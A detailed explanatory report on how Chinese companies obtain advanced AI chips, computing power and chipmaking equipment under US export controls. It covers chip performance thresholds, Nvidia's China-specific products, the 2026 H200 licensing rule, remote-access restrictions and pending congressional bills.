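# How Chinese companies obtain restricted chips, computing power and chipmaking equipment despite export controls

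## What the export controls cover and what counts as a loophole

The United States restricts the sale to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) processors, the fast memory they need, and the machines that make both. The restrictions took roughly their present shape in October 2022, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have their own, partly overlapping rules. Chinese companies have continued to obtain all of these products. Some buy weaker chips that need no licence, or stronger ones with a licence. Others rent computing power from data centres in Malaysia or Singapore, order chips from foreign factories under another company's name, or smuggle restricted goods.

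The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American export controls. These rules, set out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), forbid sending listed items to certain places, companies or uses without a government licence. BIS justified the controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), arguing that advanced chips could help China modernise its armed forces, design weapons and run mass surveillance, and that Chinese factories able to make such chips would lead to the same result.

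Those factories still fall well short of demand. US officials estimated that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The estimate is cited by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which firmly advocates tighter controls.

In this report, a workaround is any route, lawful or not, to an item or capability that the US government meant to deny. A loophole is a workaround that the rules permit, either as written or as BIS enforces them. The definition includes enforcement because BIS kept a worldwide licence requirement in its regulations for eighteen months while saying publicly that it would not enforce it.

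### Item, destination, buyer and use

A rule can restrict exports based on the item, its destination, the company that will receive it, or its intended use. Most rules combine two or three of these criteria, and each criterion leaves a different gap.

Item controls apply to goods that meet a technical description. BIS gives each type of controlled good a classification number. AI processors above a certain performance fall under 3A090, and the servers that contain them fall under 4A090. Once the description is public, a designer can build a chip that falls just outside it. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, has done so more than once. The House Select Committee describes two of its products, the L20 and the L2, as near-threshold chips that China may lawfully buy.

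A destination control restricts exports according to the country they are shipped to. The most important list here is Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and 19 others. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China for this purpose and names Macau separately. The broadest destination controls apply to every recipient in a country. The standard example is the control on machines for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced method of printing chip patterns. In 2019 the Trump administration worked with the Dutch government to keep those machines out of China, and the House Select Committee credits that policy for China's continuing inability to make 5-nanometre chips at scale. But a control on shipments to China does not cover shipments to a Chinese company's office in Kuala Lumpur, and a seller cannot easily tell whether a Malaysian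 customer will send the goods on.

Controls on buyers address part of that problem. The Entity List names companies and institutions that may receive controlled items only under licence. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* records that BIS added 140 names in December 2024 alone. The list's weakness is that it omits newly founded companies. A BIS rule would extend the controls to affiliates of listed companies, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

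AI chips are also subject to a headquarters test. The licence requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, regardless of where the chips are going, and it can apply to buyers that aren't named on any list. A gap remains when a Chinese company uses chips that another company owns. If a Singaporean company buys the chips, for example, it passes the test even if a Chinese company uses them.

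An end-use control requires a licence for any item, whoever the buyer is, if it will serve a forbidden purpose such as making advanced chips. Whether the control applies depends on what the seller knows. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so deliberate ignorance is no defence, but a seller who was convincingly deceived by the customer may have broken no rule. Uses can also change after delivery, and checking is slow. The House Select Committee quotes a letter in which members of Congress say that inspections in China need advance permission from the authorities and can take weeks or months to arrange.

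### How BIS measures a chip

The technical description of an AI chip rests on one number, total processing performance (TPP). The formula is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation).

A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of AI arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The factor of 2 counts these as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes, and multiplying by it stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter, less precise numbers.

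Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The chip runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) uses 15,832, based on a slightly less rounded speed. Nvidia also advertises a speed about twice as high for data in which many of the values are zero, but BIS does not count that speed.

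In October 2022 a chip had to exceed a limit on processing and also a limit on the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections, left the processing nearly untouched, and sold the result to China. A year later BIS dropped the connection speed and put performance density in its place, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with advanced transistors. For data-centre chips going to China, the October 2023 thresholds were these:

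| TPP | Performance density | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence required |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence required |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | "grey zone": seller must notify BIS first |
| 1,600 or more, but under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | "grey zone": seller must notify BIS first |

Chips for other purposes, such as graphics cards for games, come under 3A090 only if their TPP is 4,800 or more.

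The H100's TPP is more than three times the top threshold of 4,800. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19. The density test is meant to stop designers from avoiding the TPP threshold by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If a designer cut the H100's layout into quarters and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, and a buyer could wire four of them together. But each quarter would also have only a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19 and it would still need a licence.

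To get below the density thresholds, a designer has to use more silicon for the same performance. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres to bring its density below 1.6, which would be expensive because it is nearly as much silicon as four H100s. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 only has to keep its density below 3.2, which takes 750 square millimetres, about the size of a normal large AI chip. A designer could therefore take a chip of that size and switch off much of its circuitry. Nvidia's H20, which the company made for the Chinese market, is roughly such a chip.

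### Goods made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make them, and some of the most important chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. American law applies to these foreign-made goods in two ways.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product becomes subject to the EAR if controlled American content makes up enough of its value. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* puts the usual threshold at 25 percent, or 10 percent for destinations under sanctions. A foreign machine worth $50 million with $5 million of controlled American parts would therefore stay outside the EAR when shipped to China. In December 2024 BIS removed the threshold for certain equipment that will help make advanced chips, so that any American content makes it subject to the EAR, with exemptions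 for some allied countries.

The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can apply to a product with no American parts. The product must be the direct result of American technology or software, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is itself the direct result of American technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory relies on such equipment. There are several foreign direct product rules, and BIS has limited each to a particular combination of goods, destinations, companies or uses. Two date from December 2024. One covers chipmaking equipment bound for Macau or a D:5 country, and the other covers equipment for 16 companies with a Footnote 5 designation on the Entity List.

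Exports that require a licence are still legal if BIS approves them, and the likelihood of approval depends on its review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless the applicant gives it a reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application without a default answer. A change in review policy can therefore take a chip from practically unobtainable to widely available, even if the chip stays on the same list with the same threshold.

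### The rules by date

- October 2022: BIS restricted advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and the tools for making advanced chips on their way to China.
- October 2023: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the chip thresholds, widened the licence requirement to 43 countries and, from 17 November, introduced the headquarters test.
- December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory, more chipmaking equipment and the two newer foreign direct product rules.
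- January 2025: BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, made the licence requirement for advanced AI chips worldwide, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out the checks that foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) must run on their customers.
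- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- May 2026: BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the headquarters test had stayed in force throughout.
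- November 2026: BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force from 19 November, restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese companies, required licences for five more countries and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Sorting the workarounds

The House Select Committee divides the routes into what China "can buy" and what it "must steal". It concedes that it uses "steal" broadly, and that some of the conduct exploits gaps that the law does not clearly cover. Under "steal", for example, it puts both the companies that lied to the Taiwanese foundry TSMC about whose chips it was making and the Chinese designers who keep a chip below the transistor count at which stricter checks begin. By the committee's own account, the rule allowed designers to stay below that count. A finer division by legal status works better because it separates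 deception from conduct that the rules allow.

The simplest case is buying products that fall below the threshold. The buyer gets a weaker chip, or an older type of machine, that the technical description in the controls doesn't cover. Nobody has to hide the purchase. If Washington wants to stop these sales, it can change the threshold.

Buying under a licence is also lawful, but the word "loophole" fits it less well because BIS has reviewed and approved the transaction. Critics of the H200 sales, including the House Select Committee, argue that the approvals defeat the purpose of the controls. They may be right, but their objection is to the decision to approve the sales rather than to a gap in the rules.

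Chinese companies can use restricted chips without possessing them through remote access, which means running their work over a network on chips that someone else owns in another country. Before November 2026, this was the widest gap in the controls. The House Select Committee, writing before the new rule, called restrictions on cloud access "non-existent". Since 19 November, remote access has been lawful in small volumes, while large volumes generally need a licence. BIS and several law firms disagree about what the law was before then.

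Purchase in a gap of enforcement became possible in May 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had added a worldwide licence requirement to the EAR. BIS did not repeal the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, companies in places such as Singapore could buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence. Buyers with no Chinese parent ran little risk, because BIS had publicly said it would not enforce the requirement. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies ran a greater risk. The rule had moved the headquarters test for the most advanced chips from elsewhere in the EAR into the new worldwide requirement, so it was reasonable to wonder whether the test was suspended too. Enough people asked that BIS issued guidance in May 2026, which said that the test predated the AI Diffusion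 Rule and had never lapsed.

The remaining category is unlawful diversion, the transfer of a controlled item to a forbidden user or place without a license, after a sale that looked permissible. It includes smuggling through third countries and making false statements to a seller or foundry about who the customer is.

### A hard case: a Malaysian subsidiary and a Singaporean owner

Suppose a Chinese internet company's Malaysian subsidiary trains AI models on H100s in a Malaysian data centre. The chips never enter China, and they belong to a Singaporean firm with no Chinese owners.

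If the subsidiary had bought the chips itself, the sale would clearly have needed a licence, even with a Malaysian address, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country. That requirement took effect on 17 November 2023. Moving the servers to Shenzhen without a licence would also clearly be a violation, known as diversion.

But the Singaporean firm bought them, and it passes the headquarters test. Before November 2026, BIS was not enforcing any licence requirement for shipments to Singapore or Malaysia. The only remaining possible objection was to the use, and exporters and cloud companies widely relied on BIS advice about that. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the advice, which was that the EAR did not cover providing computing capacity because the provider ships nothing to the user. On this reading,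 the arrangement was simply use without possession, and was lawful. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) likewise states that Chinese companies could rent such capacity abroad until the new rule.

BIS now says that this was only partly true. The 2023 control applied to chips destined "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS states in the November 2026 rule that this already included a Chinese company that was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 percent of its total computing power. It adds that companies that broke the requirement should report themselves. National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting, and treats the new reading as retroactive. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable". WilmerHale points out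 that BIS had itself urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it lacked the power to control remote access without one. The bill has not become law.

BIS's reading of "for an entity" is plausible in some cases. If the Singaporean firm ordered the chips to fill a contract with one Chinese tenant who would take the whole building, they can reasonably be called chips for that tenant. The argument is much weaker if the tenant takes 51 percent of a shared site, because the earlier text includes nothing about percentages.

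From 19 November 2026 there is a second test beside the 50 percent one. A licence is necessary if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies with D:5 or Macau headquarters access to more than 12 million TPP in total. At 15,832 apiece that is 758 H100s. The two tests measure different things, share and volume, and a few invented figures show how they come apart:

| H100s in the data centre | Rented by the subsidiary | Share | TPP rented | Licence test met |
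|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | the 50 percent test |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | the 12 million test |
| 10,000 | 700 | 7% | 11.1 million | neither |

The last row holds only if no other Chinese company rents there, since BIS adds up the access of all Chinese companies, including their access at linked data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the new control covers indirect access, so the subsidiary could not avoid it by renting through a Malaysian cloud company that rents from the Singaporean one. The 12 million test would not apply if the subsidiary used the chips only to rank products or videos for customers and the exporter reported the arrangement to BIS.

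Even the Singaporean firm in the last row now needs a licence to obtain more chips for use in Malaysia. Malaysia is one of five countries that the November 2026 rule added to the licence requirement, and the exemption covers only companies with American headquarters or an American parent. For chips already in place, a data centre that was providing Chinese companies with a "significant" volume of computing power before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS has not identified which prohibition in the EAR such a licence would lift.

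## AI chips that China can buy lawfully

Since 2022 Nvidia has sold AI chips to China both below the licence thresholds and under licence. Its H20 chip began to need a licence in 2025, although neither its design nor the published thresholds had changed.

### Slower links: the A800 and H800

The October 2022 controls covered chips that reached both a processing limit, which BIS now expresses as a TPP of 4,800, and a limit of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) on links to other chips. Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training AI models at the time, reached both, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 GB/s. The version for Chinese customers, the A800, had links of 400 GB/s. Nvidia then sold China a version of the newer H100, called the H800, which kept the H100's full processing power but had links of 400 GB/s instead of 900 GB/s.

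Slow links between chips do the most harm in training, because developers spread a large model over thousands of chips that must exchange results at every step. A chip waiting for data does no useful work. Good programmers can recover much of the loss. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report, it set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip (about 15 percent) to manage traffic between chips. Some of that work would also have been necessary on H100s.

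The October 2023 thresholds, which did not depend on link speed, ended these sales. The A800 was just over the TPP limit and the H800 was far above it.

### Less processing, same memory: the H20, L20 and L2

Nvidia then brought out three chips designed to comply with the new thresholds. It has published little about them, so the figures below come from server makers and the trade press.

| Chip | Rules it was made for | What kept it clear of them | What did not count |
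|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | October 2022 | links of 400 GB/s | TPP of 4,992, the same as the A100 |
| H800 | October 2022 | links of 400 GB/s | TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H100 |
| H20 | October 2023 | TPP of 2,368, density of 2.9 | memory speed of 4,000 GB/s, links of 900 GB/s |
| L20 | October 2023 | TPP of 1,912, density of 3.1 | 48 gigabytes of memory at 864 GB/s |
| L2 | October 2023 | TPP of 1,544 | density of 5.2, 24 gigabytes of memory |

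The L2 is a slowed version of the L4, a small data-centre chip. The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 on 295 square millimetres of silicon, which gives a density of 6.6, above the limit of 5.92. Nvidia cut the L2's TPP to 1,544. Its density is still high, but the density limits don't apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. The L20 uses a chip about twice the size, 609 square millimetres, so it can have a higher TPP while keeping its density just under 3.2, where the notification requirement starts.

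The H20 is the most important of these chips. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold, and its performance density is only 2.9 because Nvidia used the H100's full die area of 814 square millimetres. It has about 15 percent of the H100's processing power, but its memory is faster, delivering 4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350 for the H100. The October 2023 thresholds did not cover memory speed.

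Memory speed matters because a chip running a language model has to read the whole model out of memory to produce each word or part of a word. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read that about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, so the H20 could in principle generate text faster for a single user. But when processing is the bottleneck, as it is in training or in reading a long document, the H100 is more than six times as fast. BIS had set its thresholds with processing in mind, and Nvidia had built a chip that was poor for training and very good for running finished models.

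### How the H20 came to need a licence

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. BIS can impose such a requirement by writing to a company, without amending the public rules. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of them. The government was therefore restricting Nvidia's chips based on two specifications that its published thresholds left out.

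Nvidia's financial results give an idea of how large the H20 trade had become before it required a license. In the quarter that ended on 27 April, Nvidia (2025) sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion afterward. Together, those amounts would have been about 15 percent of its revenue for the quarter. Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments that it no longer had a market for.

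The reversal came within four months. Fortune (2025) describes it as part of the trade truce with China and reports that the United States signalled in late July that H20 sales might resume. The government then began to review licence applications, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). By 27 August some Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. American officials had also said that they expected 15 percent of the revenue, but had not published a regulation requiring it.

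On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Although Washington had lifted its block on sales, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the following quarter, compared with billions of dollars' worth a quarter before the April letter.

Chinese companies can still buy chips that need no licence. The House Select Committee on the CCP described sales of the L20 and L2 as "relatively limited" in 2026, but newer products have attracted far more interest. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, an export-compliant Nvidia product, with a combined list price above $35 billion. However, Nvidia assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China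 in its outlook for the quarter to January 2027, so either it counts the cards under another heading or it doesn't expect to deliver many of them soon.

### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, to approved customers in China in return for a 25 percent payment. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with the rule that introduced case-by-case review of license applications.

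A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. High memory bandwidth had made the H20 attractive. BIS counts all the memory connected to the chip, whether in the same package or beside it, so moving some of it elsewhere on the board does not lower the total. BIS does not limit link speed, but the exporter has to state it.

The makers' published specifications put the two chips named in the rule in quite different positions:

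| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 trillion | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | below both limits |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 trillion | 20,918 | 6,000 GB/s | below both limits |
| Nvidia B200 | about 2,250 trillion | about 36,000 | about 8,000 GB/s | above both limits |

The H200 is at about three quarters of each limit. The MI325X, from Nvidia's main American competitor, has a TPP only 82 points below the maximum of 21,000, so BIS very probably chose that number to include it. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200's, remains under a presumption of denial.

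The favourable review is also limited to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to an H200 bound for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, to chips shipped to China from a third country, and to chips passed from one user to another inside China. BIS probably set these limits so that every licensed chip would pass through American territory, where the government can have it tested and taxed.

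### Conditions for a licence

A company's exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS measures both amounts in TPP, but for a single product this is equivalent to counting chips. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could export 500,000 to China.

A chip made only for the Chinese market could not qualify under the BIS cap, which is half of the American total, because that total would be zero, so the method behind the H20 does not work here. The American total is counted from the product's launch to the date of the application, so it can only grow. The allowance for China is largest when a chip is old and American customers have moved on to its successor.

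The exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, and that making the chips for China will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The House Select Committee argues that every H200 sent to China uses up scarce memory and packaging, and that all three big suppliers of high-bandwidth memory have warned of shortages. The certifications address this only in part, because they cover orders from Nvidia's own customers and foundry capacity. Both could still be true if Nvidia bought memory for H200s that Google wanted for its own chips.

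Before export, an American laboratory with no stake in the sale must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. It may test a sample from each batch, and BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time. The test guards against exporters obtaining a licence for a weaker chip and shipping a stronger one. It does nothing to control where the chips go afterwards.

The screening conditions require the exporter to confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, a company on the Entity List, or work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. None of these users may have remote access either. The buyer has to describe its physical security and its procedures for checking customers, and the exporter has to give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, it may not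 pass models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. Much of this depends on information from the Chinese buyer. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications, but it does not say how it would check who logs on to a server in China.

### The 25 percent payment

Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that the 25 percent Nvidia pays is an import duty, not a licence fee. Trump imposed it by proclamation at about the same time as the BIS rule. It applies to advanced chips made abroad that enter the United States and are then exported to foreign customers. Chips imported for American data centres are exempt.

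An H200 made in Taiwan therefore travels to China through the United States. Nvidia imports the chip and pays the duty, the laboratory tests the batch, and Nvidia sends the certificate to BIS and exports the chip. There would be little reason for this detour without the duty and the testing requirement. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government charges the duty on import. It may also explain why the government never wrote its 15 percent share of H20 revenue into a regulation.

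Trump had announced that the government would take a share of the sales, which is not quite the same as a duty on imports. If the value Nvidia declares at the border is lower than the price the Chinese customer pays, the government receives less than 25 percent of the revenue.

### What BIS approved

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) published the first detailed figures on licence applications. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Applications are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act allows the committee to publish them if secrecy would harm the national interest.

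*Revealed* (2026), an account of the documents by the small news site Freedom Bunker, reports that BIS had approved 21 applications for exactly 879,868 chips by 11 May, an average of about 42,000 per application. That was roughly a quarter of what the companies wanted. Under the 50 percent cap, the approved chips can all be shipped only if American customers have received at least 1.76 million H200s and MI325Xs.

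The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists the approvals for four large companies:

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All others | about 608,000 | 69.1% |

The committee singled out these four because they are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told reporters that the share going to such companies was "astonishing". The January rule's ban on military users does not automatically cover them, because it relies on the EAR's definitions of a military end user and on the Entity List, and neither matches the Pentagon's list. BIS could therefore approve a sale to Tencent without breaking its own rule, though that does not settle whether it should have. BIS or Congress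 could remove the mismatch between the lists.

More than two thirds of the approved chips were for other buyers. RTTNews' *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) mentions applications involving ByteDance and Tesla's Shanghai operations but doesn't give the number of chips each received. Reuters counted about ten approved buyers in May. The New York Times later counted about two dozen companies, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) explains that this number includes companies that assemble the servers. Some of the companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's armed forces.

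Nvidia's applications also named two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the committee, says both "are fake companies" and fronts for smuggling. According to Freedom Bunker, New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses and ownership links to firms under American sanctions. The committee's own press release calls them "possible" fronts, and Mast said only that it would be of "tremendous concern" if BIS had approved sales through them. The empty offices are a good reason to refuse a licence, or at least to ask questions, but they don't prove that anyone diverted chips.

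### What Nvidia shipped

A licence allows a sale but does not require it. Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India (2026).

Sales rose in the following months. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). That was about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue that quarter, and about half of what it had made from the H20 in the months before the April 2025 letter. The $2.4 billion covers the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H20, and *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments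 to China* (Financial Express, 2026) warns against reading it as revenue from the H200 alone.

Nvidia did not say how many chips this was, but prices allow a rough estimate. CNA reported that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, in mainland China at the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price works out to about $37,500 per chip, including a share of the rest of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips, and at $25,000 per chip it would buy 96,000. Even the higher number is about a ninth of what BIS had approved.

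On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China". She gave no reason, and Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent. The Commerce Department had issued its rule on remote access the day before, but that rule did not withdraw the case-by-case policy for the H200, so Nvidia can still apply to BIS for further licences.

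### Beijing's limits on purchases

For most of 2026, China limited imports of the H200 more tightly than the United States limited exports. Chinese companies also need their own government's permission to import the chip, which it has given sparingly. Early in the year it approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the House Select Committee cited reports that more than 400,000 chips could reach leading Chinese firms. By July, The Information, a technology publication, had reported that officials had told several companies they could buy limited quantities for training, and that the total might be under 200,000. The officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for running finished models.

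This division of labour follows from what Chinese industry officials have said openly. The House Select Committee quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, as saying that the purpose of importing chips was "to catch up better". Huawei and other domestic designers would lose the customers they need if Chinese companies used H200s for everything, but those companies' most advanced models would suffer if they had no H200s at all.

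ByteDance and Tencent received the first import licences in August, case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland. The committee's records put Tencent's allowance at 150,000. The condition is puzzling because, under the January rule, BIS presumes denial if a Chinese company wants the chips for a site in another country. Hong Kong satisfies both governments, because BIS treats it as part of China while Beijing administers it separately from the mainland.

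Hong Kong also seems to be where the chips ended up. According to CNA, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there in November, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. One source said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in recent months.

The second number fits Nvidia's accounts much better than the first. In the quarter before the $2.4 billion, China accounted for less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so the two quarters together come to less than $3.5 billion. That is under $6,000 for each of 600,000 chips, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stockpile as sold, or the sources may have been wrong about its size. Until someone explains the difference, 600,000 is a poor basis for estimating how much China has obtained.

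CNA also reports that small quantities have entered China through intermediaries and indirect routes. The people involved may be evading Beijing's import limits more than Washington's export controls. They may still be breaking American law, since a licence covers particular users and the January rule sets a presumption of denial for transfers within China.

### The AI OVERWATCH and SCALE bills

Congress may soon take part of this decision away from BIS. The AI OVERWATCH Act began as a way for Congress to review individual sales. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes the original version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The Commerce Department would notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution.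 The president could veto that resolution, so Congress would normally need two thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted.

The text has since become stricter and now includes a ban on sales and provisions against remote access. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House added provisions on overseas data centres. Accounts of the ban differ. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, while Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-quality chips. On Eastland's description, the ban would start one generation above the H200. BIS already refuses these sales, so the ban would write existing practice into law, and it would not by itself close the route that BIS opened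 in January.

As of 4 December 2026 the bill had not become law. Eastland reports that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had just given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip tracking and chipmaking equipment. Both chambers still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The year before, Nvidia had lobbied with White House support to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. This time the bills had passed the stage at which such measures are usually removed.

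As the House Select Committee describes it, the SCALE Act would replace fixed limits on the computing power China may import with a limit based on what Chinese factories can make themselves. China could import few advanced chips while it made few, and more as its production grew. The January rule instead ties the allowance to sales in the United States, so China can buy more of any chip that has already sold in large numbers there, even if its own factories make nothing comparable. The committee has urged Congress to pass the SCALE Act, but it is not among the three measures that Eastland reports as cleared for the defence bill.

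## Purchases by overseas subsidiaries and unlisted affiliates

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can try to buy it abroad through a subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore. A company on the Entity List can try to buy through a firm it owns that isn't on the list. Different rules apply to the two cases. The headquarters test covers purchases by overseas subsidiaries, but only of AI chips. The Entity List covers a much wider range of goods. BIS's Affiliates Rule would extend the list to companies that listed firms own, but it has been in force for only six weeks.

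The invented cases below show how the two rules divide the work:

| Buyer | Goods | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule, when in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| German subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese internet company | Nvidia B200 servers | licence required | does not apply |
| Unlisted Shanghai subsidiary of a listed Chinese chipmaker | machine parts that need a licence only for listed companies | does not apply | licence required |
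| Unlisted German subsidiary of a listed Chinese company | Nvidia B200 servers | licence required | licence required |

### How the headquarters test moved

In November 2023 BIS added the test to section 744.23 of the EAR, which deals with end users and end uses. It applied only if the seller had "knowledge" that the buyer or its parent was based in a restricted country. It covered the strongest chips (3A090.a in the EAR) and the grey-zone chips (3A090.b).

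In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most powerful chips into its worldwide licence requirement, in section 742.6, but did not move the test for grey-zone chips.

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters widely assumed that it would still enforce the older restrictions on shipments to China and most of the Middle East. But BIS did not mention Chinese customers elsewhere, according to *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, by Bloomberg's Mackenzie Hawkins.

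In the summer of 2025, a server maker could therefore have reasoned that section 744.23 no longer covered the B200, and that section 742.6 covered it only through a worldwide requirement that BIS had said it wouldn't enforce. It could have concluded that nothing prevented a sale to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary.

By this reasoning, the subsidiary would have faced restrictions on the weaker grey-zone chips, which were still in section 744.23, but none on the strongest chips. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, but it had given exporters very little guidance on what it did intend.

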